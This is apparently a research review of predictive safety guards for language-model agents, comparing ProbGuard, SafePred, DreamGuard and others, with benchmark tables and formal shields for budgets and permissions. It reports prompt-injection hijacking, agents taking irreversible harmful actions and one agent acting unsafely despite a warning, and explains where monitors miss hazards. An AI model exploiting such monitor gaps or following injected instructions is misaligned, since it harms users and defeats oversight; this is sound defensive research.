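An agent built from a language model receives a task in ordinary words and carries it out by calling software tools that edit files, send emails, fill in web forms or run commands. Its environment is everything those tools touch, including websites, other people's documents and the operating system, and nobody has a written model of how all of this responds.

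A breach can still become hard to avoid long before it is visible. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the version of Python in a computer's base installation to get a project's code running. The code runs, but other programs on the machine needed the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A check that looks only at the command does not detect this problem.

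### Counting what happened in recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, predicts violations from past runs. Its running example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the ten minutes are up". Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
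2. A program records runs of the agent, translates them into sequences of these states and counts the moves between states.
3. The program turns the counts into a Markov chain. If $n_{ij}$ of the $n_i$ recorded moves out of state $i$ led to state $j$, and the expert's rules allow $k_i$ different moves out of $i$, the estimated probability is
$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$
The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because no run has shown it.
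4. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from the current one. If this is below a limit $\theta$, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, the text that the language model works from.

The chain describes the agent and its surroundings together, so it gives the risk under the agent's actual policy, not under the best possible policy. A high risk may mean only that this agent usually forgets the stove, in which case a reminder can still help.

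Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
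| warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a finished task. Warnings worked much better. They cut violations by about two thirds, and agents still completed four fifths as many tasks as they did without warnings.

They also tested the method in a driving simulator, on a controller that contains no language model. With a limit of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead. The longest warning they report, 38.7 seconds, required a limit of 70%. At that limit the monitor also raised the alarm on every safe drive, so the 38.7-second warning is not evidence that it predicted the violation.

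### Asking a language model what will happen

SafePred needs neither recorded runs nor hand-chosen states. It checks agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing.

1. Before the run, a language model turns safety documents into a list of rules. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the task.
2. The agent makes a plan and proposes an action.
3. A predictor, which is also a language model, receives the task, the plan, the rules, a text version of the screen, the latest steps and the proposed action. It describes what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by causing damage that nobody can undo.
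4. The predictor lists the rules that this outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within the limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation and a suggestion, revises its plan and its action, and goes through the check again.

The predictor judges the long-term effect without simulating the steps in between. Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable, partly because an attacker can change the environment at any point.

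GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max was the predictor. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks, and WASP consists of web tasks in which a page contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent (prompt injection). Each entry gives the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules, then the share it completed.

| Guard | OS-Harm | WASP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87%, 22% | 55%, 63% |
| a safety reminder in the prompt | 95%, 16% | 77%, 55% |
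| a guard that judges only the current step | 93%, 24% | 93%, 76% |
| SafePred | 99%, 35% | 98%, 98% |

These results are strong, but they provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying a long-term risk. The unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of them, and SafePred raised this to all 44. The jump in completed tasks suggests that the predictor also catches ordinary mistakes by a fairly weak agent, such as repeating a useless action. On OS-Harm, SafePred raised the average time per task from 79 to 233 seconds.

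Related systems use the forecast differently. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removes risky tools from the agent's list before the agent chooses one, much as a pre-shield does. On ToolEmu, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, this raised a GPT-4o agent's safety rate from 42% to 99% and lowered its usefulness score from 25% to 22%. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that operate phone screens. It checks the user's instruction, then predicts the result of each tap, and refuses the whole task if either looks unsafe. With a small open model as the agent, it raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.19 to 0.60.

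*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to make the forecast and give the verdict. Training rewards a forecast for matching what happened and for leading to the right verdict. On average across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with this guard and 40% without one.

### A smaller predictor

A guard that takes seconds per action is too slow for many uses. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the written forecast with a small neural network. A language model still converts each step into a list of numbers, but it doesn't reason about them. The network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, predicts how the proposed action will change it, and computes one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. To train the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the steps before each hazardous action, giving higher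 values to steps closer to it. If either score is too high, the guard interrupts the run before the action takes effect.

The guard needs 25 milliseconds per check on average. In the same tests, SafePred needed between 7 and 19 seconds.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. On new runs from that collection, DreamGuard caught 96% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones, though judging by the percentages there were probably only 27 unsafe runs. On three other collections, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 10% to 29% of safe ones. SafePred caught 15% to 38% of unsafe runs across the four collections. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness.

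### Ignoring, consulting or obeying the forecast

Most of these tests measure only the end result, so they don't show whether the forecasts caused it. To investigate this, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared four agents under three conditions: no predictor, a predictor the agent could choose to consult, and a binding check that blocked risky actions until the agent proposed an acceptable one. The predictor followed SafePred's method and normally used the same language model as the agent.

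The table covers two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information, and each of its entries gives a safety score and a task-completion score, both out of 100. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and each of its entries gives the percentage of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe.

| Agent | Workflows, no predictor | Workflows, optional advice | Workflows, binding check | Household, no predictor | Household, optional advice | Household, binding check |
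|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 83.6 | 73.4, 84.4 | 85.1, 82.4 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 88.1 | 70.1, 88.2 | 72.2, 88.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 85.7 | 62.5, 84.2 | 74.5, 77.3 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 89.8 | 75.1, 83.3 | 78.3, 85.2 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

On the workflows, the binding check raised the safety score of all four agents, but two completed noticeably less. Optional advice helped two agents and hurt two. On the household tasks, the binding check helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash.

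Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured the unguarded Qwen agent on the workflows three times, as a baseline for different predictors, and got safety scores of 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4. On the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor, yet its share of safe successes was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available, so forecasts cannot have caused the drop. Unlike many of the smaller differences, the gains for Qwen and GLM on the workflows and for Gemini on the household tasks are well outside this range.

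The other agents rarely asked for advice in the household either. On the workflows, the four agents asked for it in only 25% to 47% of runs. After a forecast there, the agents changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but at most 20% of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe.

The binding check also used far more computation. On the workflows, the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3-fold. On the household tasks, the average roughly tripled.

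### How far ahead the forecasts held

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven prediction models on recorded runs. Each model predicted whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The tests covered actions up to the sixth in the workflows and the third in the household.

Several models caught far fewer risky actions when they had to look beyond the current one, and they identified the broken rule less often. Overall accuracy often stayed high, but that means little when most actions are harmless. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, declined comparatively little on the workflows when it judged the later action directly.

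This test is harder than a guard's task, because a guard only has to detect that a violation is coming. The predictor must predict what the agent will do next and what will follow from it, and a forecast that places the violation one action too early counts as wrong. A formal monitor avoids having to predict the agent's actions by considering every continuation, which a language model that generates one likely future cannot do.

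### From a correct forecast to a safer action

To find out whether agents made use of what the forecasts contained, Zhao and colleagues kept the binding check and changed its feedback. These are the workflow scores for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| no check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
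| result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Inverting the forecast produced the highest safety score. The check then allows actions predicted to be risky and blocks those predicted to be safe. Because most actions are safe, the agent could do very little and so broke few rules. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, inversion gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. A safety score therefore can't be interpreted without the completion score.

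The result with unrelated text is weaker evidence against forecasts than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues replaced only the predictor's explanation and kept its original verdict. The check could still stop risky actions, but the agent lost help in finding another way to do the task, and its completion score fell by 10.5 points.

Trying an action in a copy of the environment gives correct feedback about that action. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 with no loss of completed work, but made no real difference to the safety of Qwen or GLM. Poor forecasts were therefore a large part of the problem for Gemini. Qwen and GLM still broke rules over the whole run, even though the check had tested each action individually.

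One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action. The agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator had no switch for it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the hazard had not changed, but the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring would be enough. The agent poured the water and failed the safety test.

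A forecast can be accurate and still leave out the detail that a guard's verdict depends on. When Xiong and colleagues gave their guard a summary of what really happened next, 4% to 6% of attacks on three benchmarks still succeeded, compared with 5% to 9% with its own forecasts. When they trained the forecasts only to match the real future, the average attack success rate doubled, and the agent completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 68%.

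### Why the favourable results look better

SafePred's own tests and the study by Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of forecast but different agents, which may partly explain the contrast between them. GPT-4o fell for many of the hidden instructions in WASP, so a guard had many mistakes to correct. The newer agents sometimes spotted dangers without a predictor, as when one switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

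The choice of predictor explains less. Chen and colleagues used a different model from the agent's as the predictor. However, when Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen a different predictor, the gain from the binding check shrank from 8.3 points to between 2.7 and 3.7.

The measured benefit of prediction also depends on the baseline. On OS-Harm, a safety reminder in the prompt alone raised compliance from 87% to 95%, so at most a few points of SafePred's gain there require forecasting. Xiong and colleagues report an advantage of 15.9 percentage points over the average of six other defences. The advantage over the best of the six was under one point on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, and about 25 points on LPS-Bench, a test of long-term planning.

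The measures also differ. Chen and colleagues count the tasks in which a guarded agent kept to the rules, while Lin and colleagues count the recorded unsafe runs that a guard flags. SafePred can score 99% on the first measure and below 40% on the second because most agents on OS-Harm would have kept to the rules without a guard, and because SafePred's rules shape the agent's plan before SafePred makes any forecast.

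Of these studies, the one by Zhao and colleagues is the most informative about what forecasts contribute, because it varies the forecasts while keeping the agent the same. But it includes no predictor trained specifically as a safety guard, so it doesn't show that JANUS or DreamGuard would fail in the same way.

### Which guarantees are left

None of these guards has a conservative model of its environment. A language model's forecast describes what is likely, and nobody can check which possible outcomes it omits. The guards therefore can't compute a winning region or guarantee that the agent will still have a safe action at the next step. SafePred lets the agent revise its action a limited number of times, but its published algorithm doesn't specify what happens after that. Stopping the agent is often harmless in software, but not if the agent has deleted the old copy of a database and not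 yet written the new one.

Wang, Ren and colleagues come closest to the formal theory in *SafeMCP*, which defines a state as unsafe if it is a failure or if every available action is certain to lead to an unsafe state. They conclude that every other state offers an action with no risk. This is true only if outcomes don't depend on chance, because the definition doesn't count a state as unsafe if one of its actions fails only half the time. In the working system, a trained language model classifies the states, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the classifications are correct.

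With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's estimates are guaranteed to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The most lenient version of the theorem requires at least 185 runs, and the stricter one requires between 530 and 100,000 for household tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30, which is too few for either version. They also point out that the theorem doesn't account for a poor choice of states.

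DreamGuard sets its thresholds by conformal prediction on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards. The limit holds only for runs like those used for calibration. The false-alarm rate was 4% on SafetyDrift and 29% on AgentDojo. Prompt injection makes this problem worse because an attacker looks for inputs that the calibration runs don't contain.

### Permissions, budgets and workflows

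Some parts of a software environment have exact rules because programmers wrote them. A designer can compute a shield for these parts in the usual way and use the language model to assess the rest.

Take an agent that has to book a flight and a hotel for at most €1,000. If it has spent $s$, wants to make a purchase at price $p$, and may need up to $c$ for the bookings that remain, the shield allows the purchase when

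$$s + p + c \le 1000.$$

If the hotel can cost up to €300, the limit for the flight is €700. A check on the current purchase alone would accept a €900 flight, which might leave the agent unable to book the hotel within the budget.

Permissions work similarly. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. If only the agent can create such links, the shield can allow the move and block the link. If a colleague can make the folder public at any time, the colleague's action is an uncontrollable event in Ramadge and Wonham's sense, so the shield must block the move. To enforce a workflow rule such as "nobody publishes a report before its review", a shield needs only a record of which steps are complete. These shields enforce their rules whatever the language model proposes and whatever hidden instructions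 it has read, as long as every action passes through them.

Zhao and colleagues left the environments' own permissions and tool restrictions on throughout, so their results show what forecasts add to these controls but not how well forecasts could replace them.

Exact checks can't catch violations that depend on what a text means. The agent could read the confidential file and reveal its contents by summarising it in an email, without moving the file or creating a link. A shield could treat everything the agent writes after opening the file as confidential, but that would block a lot of harmless email. The alternative is to have a language model judge whether the email reveals anything confidential, but then the protection is only as good as that judgement.
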